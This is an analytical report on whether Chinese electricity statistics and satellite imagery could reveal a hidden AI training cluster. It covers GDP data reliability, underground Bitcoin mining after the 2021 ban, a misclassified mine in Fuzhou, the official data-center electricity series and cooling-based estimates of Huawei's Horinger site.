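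Clark and colleagues wrote on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, that they distrusted the ordinary index because the sharp slowdown in rail freight could simply mean that China was moving from heavy industry toward services. They expected the index to become more misleading as that shift continued.

In *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?*, Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues (2025) at the Federal Reserve Board reached a similar conclusion about more recent years. They combined many indicators, including industrial production, retail sales, property data and other countries' reported exports to China, and found that official growth had been implausibly smooth before the pandemic. Their measure of growth fell by 5 percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered by about as much, while the official rate barely moved. From 2020 the two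 stayed close, and both were around 5 percent by the end of 2024. However, the method assumes that official GDP gives the right long-run trend and uses the other indicators only to estimate fluctuations around it, so it could miss a steady exaggeration of two percentage points a year.

The Rhodium Group, a research firm, avoids that assumption by estimating household spending, investment, government spending and trade separately. Rosen, Wright and colleagues (2025) estimate in *China's Economy* that growth in 2025 was 2.5 to 3.0 percent, about half of the 5.2 percent that China reported for the first three quarters. Investment accounts for most of the difference. An official survey of investment in buildings, roads and equipment showed that spending from July to November was 11 percent lower than a year earlier, yet the GDP figures still showed investment adding to growth. These official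 figures contradict each other, but Rosen and colleagues say the survey fell so fast that they doubt its reliability, so their estimate depends on which figures to believe.

Other recent estimates fall in between. Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026) quotes the Bank of Finland's research institute, which put 2025 growth about one percentage point below the official 5.0 percent and fourth-quarter growth at 3.3 percent. New York Fed economists writing on Liberty Street Economics in 2025 found that growth from 2021 to 2024 had been moderately slower than reported. The San Francisco Fed's *The China Cyclical Activity Tracker*, which counts electricity production as one of eight indicators, showed activity about half a standard deviation below its trend over the year to the end of 2025, which is somewhat weak by China's recent standards. The tracker does not give a growth rate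 that can be compared with the official one.

### Electricity use has outgrown reported GDP

Sceptics of China's GDP figures used to cite electricity use because it grew more slowly than reported GDP. From 2021 it usually grew faster, as Yicai's *China's electricity use keeps growing faster than GDP in 2024* (2025) describes. The China Electricity Council puts average growth in electricity use from 2021 to 2025 at 6.6 percent a year, compared with 5.4 percent for GDP. At those rates, electricity use rose about 38 percent over the five years and the economy grew about 30 percent.

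| Period | Growth in electricity use (%) | Reported GDP growth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| 2024 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| 2025 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Average, 2021–25 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| January–September 2026 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

Rosen and colleagues think China exaggerated its growth most in these years, when the old reasoning would imply that it was understating it. If they are right that the economy grew by only 2.4 to 2.8 percent in 2024, electricity use grew roughly two and a half times as fast.

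Electricity use in China can grow faster than GDP because electricity has been replacing other fuels. Someone who trades a petrol car for an electric one uses more electricity without necessarily adding anything to GDP. Charging and battery-swapping stations used 150 billion kWh in the first ten months of 2026, nearly 56 percent more than a year earlier. In October they accounted for about half of the increase in national electricity use (Zhou 2026, *Household Electricity Use Fell 6.4% in October*).

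An analyst could try to correct for this. A statistics official at the Council, quoted in *China Electricity Council forecasts a 5% to 6% year-on-year growth* (2025), said electricity use had been growing about 1.2 times as fast as GDP. Dividing the 5.0 percent rise in electricity use in 2025 by 1.2 gives economic growth of 4.2 percent, close to the Finnish estimate. But the 1.2 ratio is calculated from official GDP. If GDP had really grown half as fast, the true ratio would have been about 2.4, and the same calculation would give 2.1 percent. Electricity data cannot settle the argument unless the effect of electrification can be measured separately.

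In 2026 the older pattern returned. Electricity use grew 5.3 percent in the first half of the year (Chu, 2026, *China's power use rises 5.3% in H1, showing strong economic activity*), but by September growth had slowed to 1.2 percent, according to the National Energy Administration. Reported GDP growth rose from 4.3 percent in the second quarter to 4.5 percent in the third (Xinhua, 2026, *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3*).

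Much of this was again due to the weather, since typhoons and cooler days reduced air conditioning. Excluding households, electricity use rose by about 4.7 percent in the first nine months, almost the same as GDP. Use outside the home still slowed, growing by only about 2.4 percent in September and 2.8 percent in October. Shops and offices also need less cooling in mild weather, and Zhou reports that the four most energy-intensive industries used 0.8 percent less electricity in October than a year earlier. The figures are compatible with a modest exaggeration of GDP, but they can also be explained without one.

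### From national totals to a single site

National electricity totals have been more reliable than provincial GDP figures. Wallace's results suggest that officials distorted the electricity totals less, and these totals have shown large falls when the government would have preferred growth. The reports from 2012 are a serious exception, but they concern pressure to hide a broad decline. It is reasonable to assume that officials report the national total fairly honestly, especially over a full year.

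This is very weak evidence of whether the data include an individual AI cluster. China used 10.4 trillion kWh in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). A cluster drawing a full gigawatt all year would use 8.8 billion kWh, or about 0.08 percent of that. China publishes the growth rate to one decimal place, and a tenth of a percentage point is about 10 billion kWh. The government could therefore leave the cluster out and change the published growth rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

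Economists' methods for testing national figures would not catch the omission either. Wallace had about 300 combinations of province and year, enough to detect a difference of one percentage point despite ordinary variation, but a hidden cluster might affect only one county, once. Satellite images of city lights would not help, because a windowless building full of chips can draw as much power as a city and give off very little light.

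Wallace trusted electricity figures because nobody's career depended on them. By the same reasoning, an analyst should be less confident in the figures for a secret training cluster, because its load would be politically sensitive and therefore the figure officials would be most likely to falsify. A government hiding a cluster would want its electricity use to look smaller or more ordinary, whereas provincial leaders seeking promotion exaggerate growth.

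In Wallace's account and in the reports from 2012, local officials were misleading a central government that wanted the truth. If Beijing hid a cluster of its own, it would still need accurate totals to plan power plants and keep the grid stable. It could therefore include the cluster's electricity in the national figure but record it under some unremarkable industry. The national total would be correct, but the monthly figure for electricity used by internet data services would exclude the cluster. Soviet censors similarly let the press print the true length of a power line with a false destination. Local owners can also conceal a load from Beijing, as some Bitcoin miners did after the government banned their business in 2021.

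## Bitcoin mining in China before and after the 2021 ban

Bitcoin miners run computers that guess numbers, and the Bitcoin network pays the miner who first finds a valid one. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners look for cheap power and normally keep their machines on day and night. A large mine's metered electricity use looks much like that of an AI training cluster. When China banned mining in 2021, the owners of a great deal of computing hardware gained a reason to hide it from state-controlled grid companies. The ban is therefore the closest available test of whether a state-owned grid company notices computing that its owners want to keep unreported.

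Analysts measure mining by hashrate, the number of guesses per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses every second.

### The search for miners

Beijing had discouraged mining for several years before the ban. In 2018 it asked local governments to help mining companies leave the business and forbade new projects, according to the state newspaper China Daily. Many companies stayed, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China’s Bitcoin mining exodus* puts China's share of the world's hashrate at 75.5 percent in September 2019 and 46 percent in April 2021.

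Electricity use seems to have been one reason for the harsher policy of 2021. *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?* (2021), a Bloomberg report published by Fortune, cites an unnamed source who said the authorities acted after concluding that mining farms were a key cause of rising coal demand in parts of the country, and that this demand was encouraging illegal and dangerous coal extraction. If the source is right, the government could see mining's effect on regional energy use while most miners still had little reason to hide.

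Inner Mongolia cracked down on mining first, followed by regions including Xinjiang, Qinghai and Sichuan. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, later added mining to its list of industries to eliminate (TechNode, *Chinese government pledges to eliminate crypto mining*, 2022).

Yunnan, a southwestern province that then had about 5 percent of world mining, focused on mines missing from the grid's records. According to Fortune (2021), its energy bureau told local authorities to pursue miners who bypassed the grid by buying directly from power stations. The grid company has no meter at such a mine. It might notice the missing power, but only if someone compared what the station delivered with what it should have delivered.

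Authorities in Zhejiang and Jiangsu, two rich east-coast provinces, searched state-owned companies and government agencies. They found hundreds of miners using electricity at public institutions, as Bloomberg reported in Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021). The grid's meters would normally have recorded this power as part of an existing customer's consumption. A few dozen machines in a large office complex raise its bill only slightly.

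In November 2021 the government also planned to charge miners punitive electricity prices, according to the Singapore Management University page *China rectifies mining of cryptocurrency, plans to impose punitive electricity charges*. A grid company can charge a special price only to customers it has identified as miners, so the plan gave miners another reason to describe their business as something else.

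### Estimates of how much mining remained

Estimates of Bitcoin mining in China rely on miners' IP addresses, because an illegal industry can't be surveyed the way the EIA tried to survey American miners in 2024. Most miners join a pool, a service that combines its members' computing power and divides the rewards. The pool's operator can see each member's IP address, which usually reveals the country. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collected country totals from several pools, and Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor, has published newer figures.

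| Period | China's share of world hashrate (%) | China's hashrate (EH/s) | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2021 | near 0 | near 0 | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3 | 30 | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1 | about 40 | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14.1 | 145 | Hashrate Index |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2 | 115 | Hashrate Index |

The jump in September 2021 is suspicious. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) argues that miners could hardly have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. It suggests that many Chinese miners kept running through the summer behind foreign proxy services, which made their machines appear to be abroad, and switched to Chinese proxies once they felt safer.

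Cambridge's figures support this explanation. Its data for the United States and China imply that the world total rose by about 16 EH/s, from 121 in August to 137 in September, while China's reported hashrate rose by 30. The rest of the world would have had to lose about 14 EH/s, even though mining in Kazakhstan, one of the largest producers, was growing. Roughly half of China's apparent return therefore probably came from machines that were already running in August under foreign addresses.

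Many miners stopped, at least for a time. Analysts can estimate the world's total hash rate from how often valid guesses appear, which miners cannot disguise by using a proxy. On 27 June 2021 the total fell to 57 EH/s, less than a third of its level before the ban.

The method has other weaknesses. According to Cambridge's methodology page, the pools that supplied data had 32 to 38 percent of the world's hashrate, and pools once based in China dominated the sample. One pool's data placed so much mining in Zhejiang that the researchers assumed the addresses were false and spread the amount over other provinces. They also recorded 3 percent of world mining in Germany and 2 percent in Ireland, though they knew of no significant mines in either country. They expect such errors to be moderate in normal times, because a distant proxy slows the connection and costs the miner money. The months after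 a ban are not normal, so "near zero" is not a reasonable estimate of China's share for summer 2021, although "about a fifth" is reasonable for late 2021.

Hashrate Index combines pool data with data on the trade in mining machines and the spread of the software that controls them, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). It does not list electricity data among its inputs either. Sales by the manufacturer Canaan provide some supporting evidence. Canaan made 30.3 percent of its sales in China in 2024, up from 2.8 percent in 2022, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. However, some buyers may have sent their machines abroad. Hashrate Index may also already count some of these sales, so the two sources may not be fully independent.

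Enforcement has continued to affect Bitcoin mining in China. The CCPress, a news site, reports that China's share of Bitcoin mining fell to 11.7 percent in early 2026, after a crackdown in Xinjiang in December 2025. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, China's estimated hashrate fell by about a fifth, while the world total fell by about 9 percent. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) attributes the worldwide decline mainly to a halving of the Bitcoin price, and China's decline partly to enforcement in Xinjiang.

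These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much power the mines use:

power = guesses per second × energy per guess

Bitmain's S19 Pro, a popular machine from 2020, uses about 29.5 joules per trillion guesses, and its S21, from 2024, uses about 17.5. At 115 EH/s, the Chinese mines would draw 3.4 GW if they all used the S19 Pro and 2.0 GW if they all used the S21, not counting cooling. Even if Hashrate Index has overstated Chinese mining by a factor of two, at least a gigawatt of prohibited computing was running in China five years after the ban. This load would still be hard to see in national statistics, since 2.0 to 3.4 GW is between 0.2 and 0.3 percent of the country's annual electricity use.

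Grid companies may have noticed the mining. Miners told Reuters that they were using cheap power in Xinjiang that the region could not send elsewhere, according to Coinspeaker. A power station operator with electricity it can't otherwise sell has little reason to report a paying customer, and neither does a local government that wants the income. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* also reports that miners have taken advantage of a data center boom in some energy-rich provinces. Mines attract less attention where officials already expect heavy electricity use from computing.

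### Why a training cluster is harder to scatter

Most of the surviving mines are probably poor models for a training cluster. Cambridge lists small, scattered sites and off-grid power among the main ways miners avoided the ban. A mining machine works alone and needs only an ordinary internet connection, so an owner can divide 10 MW among a hundred sites that each draw 100 kW, about as much as a supermarket. The chips in a training cluster exchange data constantly over very fast links. Companies can link several buildings or even cities for one training run, but each site is still normally large.

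Miners can also switch off at any time and lose only the income from the hours they are off, because each guess is independent of the last. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, told Philpot that miners can power down instantly when electricity is short, and that the AI capacity replacing them cannot yet do this. The operator of a training run can save the model and stop, but this leaves much more expensive hardware idle and delays the model. A grid company therefore has more chances to observe a large, steady load in one place from a cluster than from a mine.

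Mines are easier to find than training clusters in another respect. To earn anything, a miner must send its guesses to the Bitcoin network, usually through a pool that sees an address, while a training cluster can run for months without reporting to any outside service. Without the pool data, outsiders might have believed that the ban had worked.

The miners were also hiding from a central government that could demand the grid companies' records. A foreign analyst looking for a cluster that the government wanted to hide would not have access to those records. If even the government had trouble finding gigawatts of mining, the published electricity data would be of little use to that analyst.

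### Xiao Yi and the mine in Fuzhou

One Chinese cryptocurrency mine was about as large as a major training cluster. It was in Fuzhou, Jiangxi (not the Fuzhou that is the capital of Fujian). In 2017 Xiao Yi, the city's Communist Party secretary and most powerful official, led a delegation to Germany to arrange a $1.69 billion "supercomputer computing service center" with the German company Genesis Mining and a local firm. The center turned out to be the mine, according to TechNode's *Corrupt Chinese official case offers clues on the country’s crypto mining ban* (2021).

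China Daily reports that the mining company ran about 160,000 machines and used about 10 percent of Fuzhou's electricity from 2017 to 2020. To hide what the company was doing, Xiao told city departments to make up statistics and change the classification of its electricity use. He also pushed government bodies to give it more than 2.4 billion yuan in loans, guarantees and other support, partly for a new data center. The state broadcaster CCTV gave a similar account in a January 2023 program in which Xiao apologized. According to Shen (2023), in *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes*, CCTV said the company had posed as a big data and cloud computing business, and that Xiao had told it to "put up a performance" when other officials came to inspect it.

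In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. Shen reports that the court found he had broken national rules by giving mining companies financial and electricity-related support between 2017 and 2021. Most of the bribery was unrelated to this support. He had taken about 125 million yuan from various companies and people since 2008.

The conviction confirms that Xiao helped the miners get electricity. The number of machines, the 10 percent share and the false statistics come from state media, which had an interest in making a disgraced official look bad. The number of machines and the 10 percent share are plausible, because they are consistent with each other. Bitmain's S9, a common mining machine of the time, drew about 1.3 kW, so 160,000 of them would draw a little over 200 MW. If Fuzhou's roughly 3.6 million people used electricity at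 the 2020 Chinese average per head, a tenth of the city's consumption would be an average load of about 220 MW. The close match is partly luck, since Jiangxi uses less than the average and the company may have had other kinds of machine.

A load of 200 MW is twenty times that of the example cluster with 10,000 H100s. A power company could not reliably supply a city without tracking a tenth of its demand, so it almost certainly had the readings. The falsification that China Daily describes took place afterward, when officials decided how to classify the mining company and what to put in the statistics. Xiao controlled the departments that did this work, much as the provincial leaders in Wallace's study controlled the people who calculated GDP.

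This is a single case, which became public because Xiao was investigated for corruption. Officials elsewhere may have resisted similar pressure, or given in to it without anyone finding out. But the case shows that a mine on the scale of a large cluster could run for about three years on a state-owned grid without its real business appearing in official statistics.

### How misclassification hides a load

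Electricity customers are assigned to categories, usually based on what they report. The category determines the price and where the customer's electricity use appears in the statistics. A false description or a clerk's carelessness can put a customer in the wrong category. In Fuzhou, an official ordered the misclassification.

Since the city's total stays correct, an analyst would have to look for a category whose electricity use has grown faster than its production. Suppose a city's records attribute 60 percent of its electricity to factories, but a mine actually used 10 of those 60 percentage points. One-sixth of the recorded factory use would then not have produced any goods. An inspector with access to company accounts could find a discrepancy that large. It would be much harder to find if officials had also invented matching production figures, as the made-up statistics in Fuzhou might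 have allowed. In a province's records, the same mine would be a much smaller part of the factory total, and ordinary changes in efficiency could explain the discrepancy.

Misclassification can also inflate data center statistics, because a mine mistaken for a cloud computing company may add electricity use unrelated to AI. The total can therefore be too high even if it omits the site an analyst is looking for.

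## China's monthly figure for electricity used by internet data services

China's National Energy Administration publishes a monthly national figure for the electricity used by "internet data services". It is the closest thing in Chinese statistics to a public measure of data center electricity use, and the United States has no monthly equivalent. The agency reported 9.9 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kWh) for October 2026, 34.7 percent more than a year earlier. The total for January to October was 89.2 TWh, up 40.8 percent.

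October has 744 hours, so the average load was:

9.9 TWh ÷ 744 hours = 13.3 GW

That is about 1.1 percent of the 870.9 TWh used nationwide. The growth rate implies about 7.35 TWh for October 2025, or an average load of 9.9 GW, so the category's average load rose by about 3.4 GW in a year. Because total electricity use was growing slowly, this small category accounted for 18.9 percent of October's national increase, according to an official at the China Electricity Council whom Zhou interviewed.

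The figures for the first half of the year come from Xinhua's *China's Power Use Rises as AI, High-tech Industries Drive Demand* (2026), and those for July come from China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026). Subtracting the figures for the other periods from the ten-month total leaves about 20.0 TWh for August and September together.

| Period in 2026 | Electricity used (TWh) | Growth on a year earlier (%) | Average load (GW) |
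|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | 49.4 | 44 | 11.4 |
| July | 9.9 | 40.1 | 13.3 |
| August–September | about 20.0 | about 37 | 13.7 |
| October | 9.9 | 34.7 | 13.3 |

The load hardly changed between July and October, but this is weak evidence that construction has slowed. Owners may have been adding fewer servers, or lower cooling demand in the milder weather could have offset the load from new ones. If cooling and other overhead fell from 40 percent of the computing load in July to 30 percent in October, the same 13.3 GW would run 8 percent more computing equipment. Weather also affects the comparison with October 2025, which was unusually hot.

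### A new series

The administration seems to have added the figure to its monthly releases in early 2026. Xinhua's *China's power use sees steady growth in November* (2026) gives no number for internet data services, and neither does China Information News's *China's Electricity Use Exceeds 10 Trillion kWh for the First Time in 2025* (2026), which covers the annual results. Only growth rates for broader groups were published in January. Electricity use in 2025 rose by more than 30 percent in internet and related services, according to Xinhua, and by 17 percent in IT-related industries as a whole, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026).

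GMT8 Press's *National Energy Administration* (2026) reports that in late April officials said internet data services and electric vehicle charging had together contributed 0.8 percentage points of the first quarter's 5.2 percent growth in electricity use.

The authorities must have been collecting the data for longer, because they can compare 2026 with earlier years. Outsiders can use the growth rates to estimate the 2025 figures, but they have less than a year of published figures for judging how much the total normally varies.

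### What the category covers

The category "internet data services" comes from the Standardization Administration of China's *Industrial Classification for National Economic Activities* (2017). It belongs to division 64, internet and related services, and includes cloud computing, cloud storage and large-scale data processing. Telecom companies fall under division 63, and hosting other companies' servers falls under division 65, with software and information technology. A separate standard, *Industrial Classification for National Economic Electricity Consumption Activities* (2018), governs how the power industry classifies its customers.

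The *Industrial Classification* categorizes an organization by the activity that adds the most value among those it does for others. Work it does only for itself is "ancillary" and doesn't change the category. A data center that a bank runs for its own use should therefore count as banking. However, a site can count separately if it mainly does one thing, operates fairly independently and has its own record of income and spending. If the bank turned its data center into a subsidiary that sold cloud services, the same building could move into internet data services, and the published figure would rise without any increase in electricity use.

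The electricity used by an AI company's training cluster may or may not appear under internet data services. If the company earns most of its money from an online shop or an app, the cluster might count as part of that business instead. If the company rents chips from a cloud provider, the electricity would more likely appear under internet data services.

Telecom operators also sell cloud services, but their main business is telecoms, so the category may miss data centers that they have not set up as separate units. By the same reasoning, a ministry's data center would be counted under public administration, and a military cluster would be counted with the rest of the armed forces' electricity use. These are inferences from general rules, and the grid companies may classify such sites differently.

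The grid companies also have limited information about their customers. Wang, Han and Wei (2025) explain in *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* that several Chinese agencies oversee data center projects and often approve them before involving the grid company. The grid company then has to rely on the developer's declared power demand, without details such as the number of server racks. Smaller data centers may share a meter with the offices around them. A false description could therefore put a cluster in the wrong category, as happened with the cryptocurrency mine in Fuzhou.

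A grid company could search its own meter data for the missing sites. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which software distinguished data centers from other buildings with an accuracy of 85 to 90 percent or more. Because data centers are rare, software this accurate can still flag more ordinary buildings than data centers. Suppose a city has 10,000 large buildings, 100 of them with data centers, and the software is right 90 percent of the time about both kinds. It would find 90 of the data centers and wrongly flag 990 other buildings. Inspectors could still check those 1,080 buildings much faster than all 10,000, but a foreign analyst has no meter readings or inspectors.

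### Independent estimates are much higher

The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* projects that China's data centers will use about 175 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 170 percent, which implies that they used about 103 TWh in 2024. The official figure for that year seems to have been about half that, since the China Electricity Council said that the 49.4 TWh used in the first half of 2026 was close to the total for 2024.

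The difference in scope could explain the whole gap. The IEA counts the data centers of cloud and hosting firms and also those that companies run for themselves, many of which the Chinese category probably leaves out. But the IEA's figure is also uncertain, because its model relies heavily on server shipments, and Wang and colleagues point out that many servers sit idle or do little work after delivery. The IEA acknowledges substantial uncertainty about how much electricity data centers use today.

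*Lighting Up the Green Cloud* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a Greenpeace study with experts from North China Electric Power University, estimates that China's data centers used about 161 TWh in 2018. That is more than the IEA's figure implies for 2024, and about three times the official figure for that year. Consumption can hardly have fallen during a long building boom, so these estimates must differ in what they cover, or at least one must be badly wrong. Published estimates of the world's data center consumption in 2020 also vary widely, from 196 to 1,200 TWh, according to Wang and colleagues.

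The official series has been catching up with the IEA's projection, which works out to growth of about 18 percent a year and would bring China to roughly 143 TWh in 2026. If November and December match October, the official total for 2026 will be about 109 TWh. That would be three-quarters of the IEA's number, up from half two years earlier.

China may have built data centers faster than the IEA expected. The sites in the official category may also be growing faster than ordinary company server rooms. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centers worldwide rose 50 percent in 2025, compared with 17 percent for all data centers. A third possibility is that grid companies have been moving existing customers into the category as officials have begun to pay attention to it. The published growth rate would then overstate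 the real one, unless the administration had revised the earlier figures to match. The first two explanations seem likely to account for most of the growth, because demand for AI computing is large, but the public figures do not rule out some reclassification.

### One cluster in the national figure

The administration rounds the monthly figure to the nearest 0.1 TWh. Over October, that is an average load of:

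0.1 TWh ÷ 744 hours = 134 MW

A cluster smaller than this may not change the published figure. The example cluster of 10,000 H100s, drawing 10 MW, would use 0.0074 TWh in October, which gives it about a 7 percent chance of raising the rounded total. A 100 MW cluster would have about a 74 percent chance.

Even if the figure changed, an outsider would not know that a particular cluster had caused it. The category's load grew by about 3.4 GW over the year, equivalent to a new 134 MW site every two weeks. A gigawatt cluster would use 0.74 TWh in October, about 7.5 percent of the category's total. The jump would be conspicuous if the cluster started at full power in a single month, but owners usually bring such sites into service building by building, and an extra 100 MW a month would look like ordinary growth.

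The series is more useful for estimating how much AI hardware China might be adding overall. At 10.6 to 12.6 MW per 10,000 H100s, another 3.4 GW could run 2.7 to 3.2 million of them. The number added was probably lower, because ordinary cloud servers must account for some of the growth. It could be higher if owners replaced old servers with AI chips, or if large clusters fall outside the category.

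Xing Yiteng, an official at the National Energy Administration, attributed the rapid growth of internet data services and vehicle charging to AI and electric vehicles, according to Zhitongcaijing (2026). But the administration does not divide the internet data services figure into AI and other computing, or into training and inference, so an analyst cannot separate training from other uses. The monthly total also omits the hourly changes in load that might help distinguish training from inference.

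### Provincial and city figures

A provincial total would make a single cluster easier to notice, but the available figures are mostly growth rates. S&P Global reports that electricity use by internet data services in Guizhou, a southwestern province with many data centers, rose 95 percent in 2025. At Huawei Cloud's data center in Gui'an, also in Guizhou, it rose 56.9 percent. If the category includes the Huawei site, Guizhou's other sites must together have grown by more than 95 percent. An analyst cannot convert these rates to megawatts without a starting level, since a rise from 100 to 195 MW and one from 1,000 to 1,950 MW are both 95 percent.

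The press also occasionally reports figures for individual companies. Ding's *2025 Electricity Use Exceeds 10 Trillion kWh: What Does It Mean?* quotes a manager at the chipmaker Hua Hong, whose Wuxi company used over 43 percent more electricity in 2025. Such figures usually illustrate stories about industrial success, so they are unlikely to include a cluster that the government wants to hide.

Some cities publish totals for all their customers. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Key Performance Indicators for the Sustainability of Shanghai's Electricity Supply (2025)* (2026) reports that the city consumed 208.9 TWh in 2025, up 5.3 percent, with a peak load of 42.16 GW. A 100 MW cluster running all year would use 0.88 TWh, or about 0.4 percent of the total. A gigawatt cluster would use 8.8 TWh, equal to most of the year's increase of about 10.5 TWh. An analyst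 would still have to separate the cluster's use from the effect of the weather, because Shanghai had 54 hot days that year.

Officials in Beijing have had more detailed regional data for years. The National Energy Administration's *Statistical Survey System for Monitoring the Energy Industry* (2018) required State Grid and China Southern Power Grid to report generation, power received from elsewhere and peak load for each provincial grid by 1 p.m. on the next working day. The administration did not publish the data but circulated monthly compilations on its internal network. Those rules ran until July 2021. The daily forms did not divide consumption by industry, and they counted only power under the control of grid dispatchers, so they could have omitted a data center with its own independent generator.

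Officials can send inspectors to individual data centers. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Handbook for Special Inspections of Data Center Energy Efficiency* (2024) covers companies' own checks, the initial review of their results and the calculation of PUE from measurements. To calculate PUE, an inspector measures the electricity used by the computing equipment. Dividing that by the number of hours measured gives the site's average IT power, which an outsider would otherwise have to estimate from chips, cooling equipment or substations.

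## Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has an AI data center in the Horinger New Area, part of the city of Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. The grid company does not publish the site's power draw, but Epoch AI estimated it, mainly by counting cooling equipment in satellite images.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's IT power, which excludes cooling, at 170 MW as of August 2026. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that this power runs the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. That would make Horinger one of the largest AI data centers in China, with about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

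Outsiders did not need electricity data to find the site. Land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models. As with the Soviet uranium plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, outsiders knew the location and wanted to learn the facility's size.

### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data center's owner has to install enough cooling for the chips it plans to run. Much of the cooling equipment in modern AI data centers is on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it.

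Epoch AI first identifies the type of cooling equipment. An air-cooled chiller is a box with a grid of small fans on top. A cooling tower, which gets rid of heat by evaporating water, has fewer and much larger fans, each several feet across according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Telling them apart and counting the fans requires images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. Misidentifying the equipment can ruin the estimate. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

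The analysts then count the units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space each unit takes up. They estimate how much heat a unit of a given size can remove from their comparison of these features with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 MW using standard conversions.

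The last step converts heat into IT power:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because power supplies and lights also give off heat that the equipment has to remove.

The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, so counting buildings alone would overestimate its AI capacity. In the North zone, Cottier and Bye found one building with three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another with no visible cooling equipment. Nothing had changed there for at least six months. Modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so with so little cooling, these buildings probably don't hold many. Four finished buildings in the West and South zones had much more cooling, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

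Product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. In practice, the model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere its results were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. But the analysts had adjusted the model to fit these reference figures, so it may be less accurate at new sites. Their usual margin, a factor of 1.4 either way, is safer to use and gives a range of 204 to 400 MW for the four buildings at Horinger.

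The method also fails when the cooling equipment is out of sight. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips.

### Substations and backup generators

A substation gives a second estimate, because its transformers limit how much power a site can draw from the grid for long. Analysts can estimate the capacity of visible transformers from their number and size. The Federation of American Scientists warns against confusing a substation with a switchyard, which directs power along different lines without changing the voltage and usually has no transformers. Charles Reeves had similar difficulty interpreting the dots on the Sverdlovsk control board.

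Substations in China are often indoors, where satellite images can't show the transformers, and the cables may run underground. Owners also put transformers indoors to reduce noise or, in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, to control their temperature, so an indoor substation doesn't imply that the owner is hiding something. Epoch AI bases its estimate for Horinger on cooling equipment, not substation capacity.

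Backup generators are easier to recognize because they appear as rows of narrow boxes without fans. In the United States, air-quality permits often list the capacity of each generator. Owners often install enough to run the whole site, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup, so counting generators can greatly underestimate a site's power capacity. At Horinger, the generators stand in enclosures beside the buildings, and the analysts used them to judge whether a building was finished, not how much power it could draw.

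### Signs that a building is running

Cooling equipment shows how much computing a building could support, but a finished building may still be empty. The best sign of activity at Horinger was that the fans were turning. Many satellites record colors a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade appears in a slightly different place in each color and leaves colored ghost images in the combined picture. Epoch AI saw these ghost images on three of the four buildings.

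Water vapor is another sign of use. In March 2026 there seemed to be condensed vapor above some of the towers on Building 1, which had been running since the previous summer. Building 4 had towers but no visible vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so the analysts concluded that it was not yet running at full capacity. The missing vapor alone would have been weak evidence, because a tower's plume is often invisible in warm or dry air. By May the crane was gone, and there was better evidence of use: fans were moving and cars were parked in front of the building. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* uses the same combination of evidence at an American site.

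None of these signs shows how heavily the chips are used, because fans also run during tests and parked cars may belong to the people installing the servers.

Thermal images can show which equipment is warm. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) published a 3.5-meter-resolution thermal image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company said the image showed which substations and cooling systems were under load, and *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes distinct heat signatures from rooftop chillers and transformers. Thermal images could help identify which Chinese substations are under load if the heat shows through the roof. Images taken at night could also show whether a site runs around the clock.

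Estimating power use from a thermal image is harder. A cooling tower gets rid of most of its heat by evaporating water, so it can handle a large load without looking very hot. A thermal image also doesn't show whether a site is a Bitcoin mine or a training cluster, since both turn electricity into heat.

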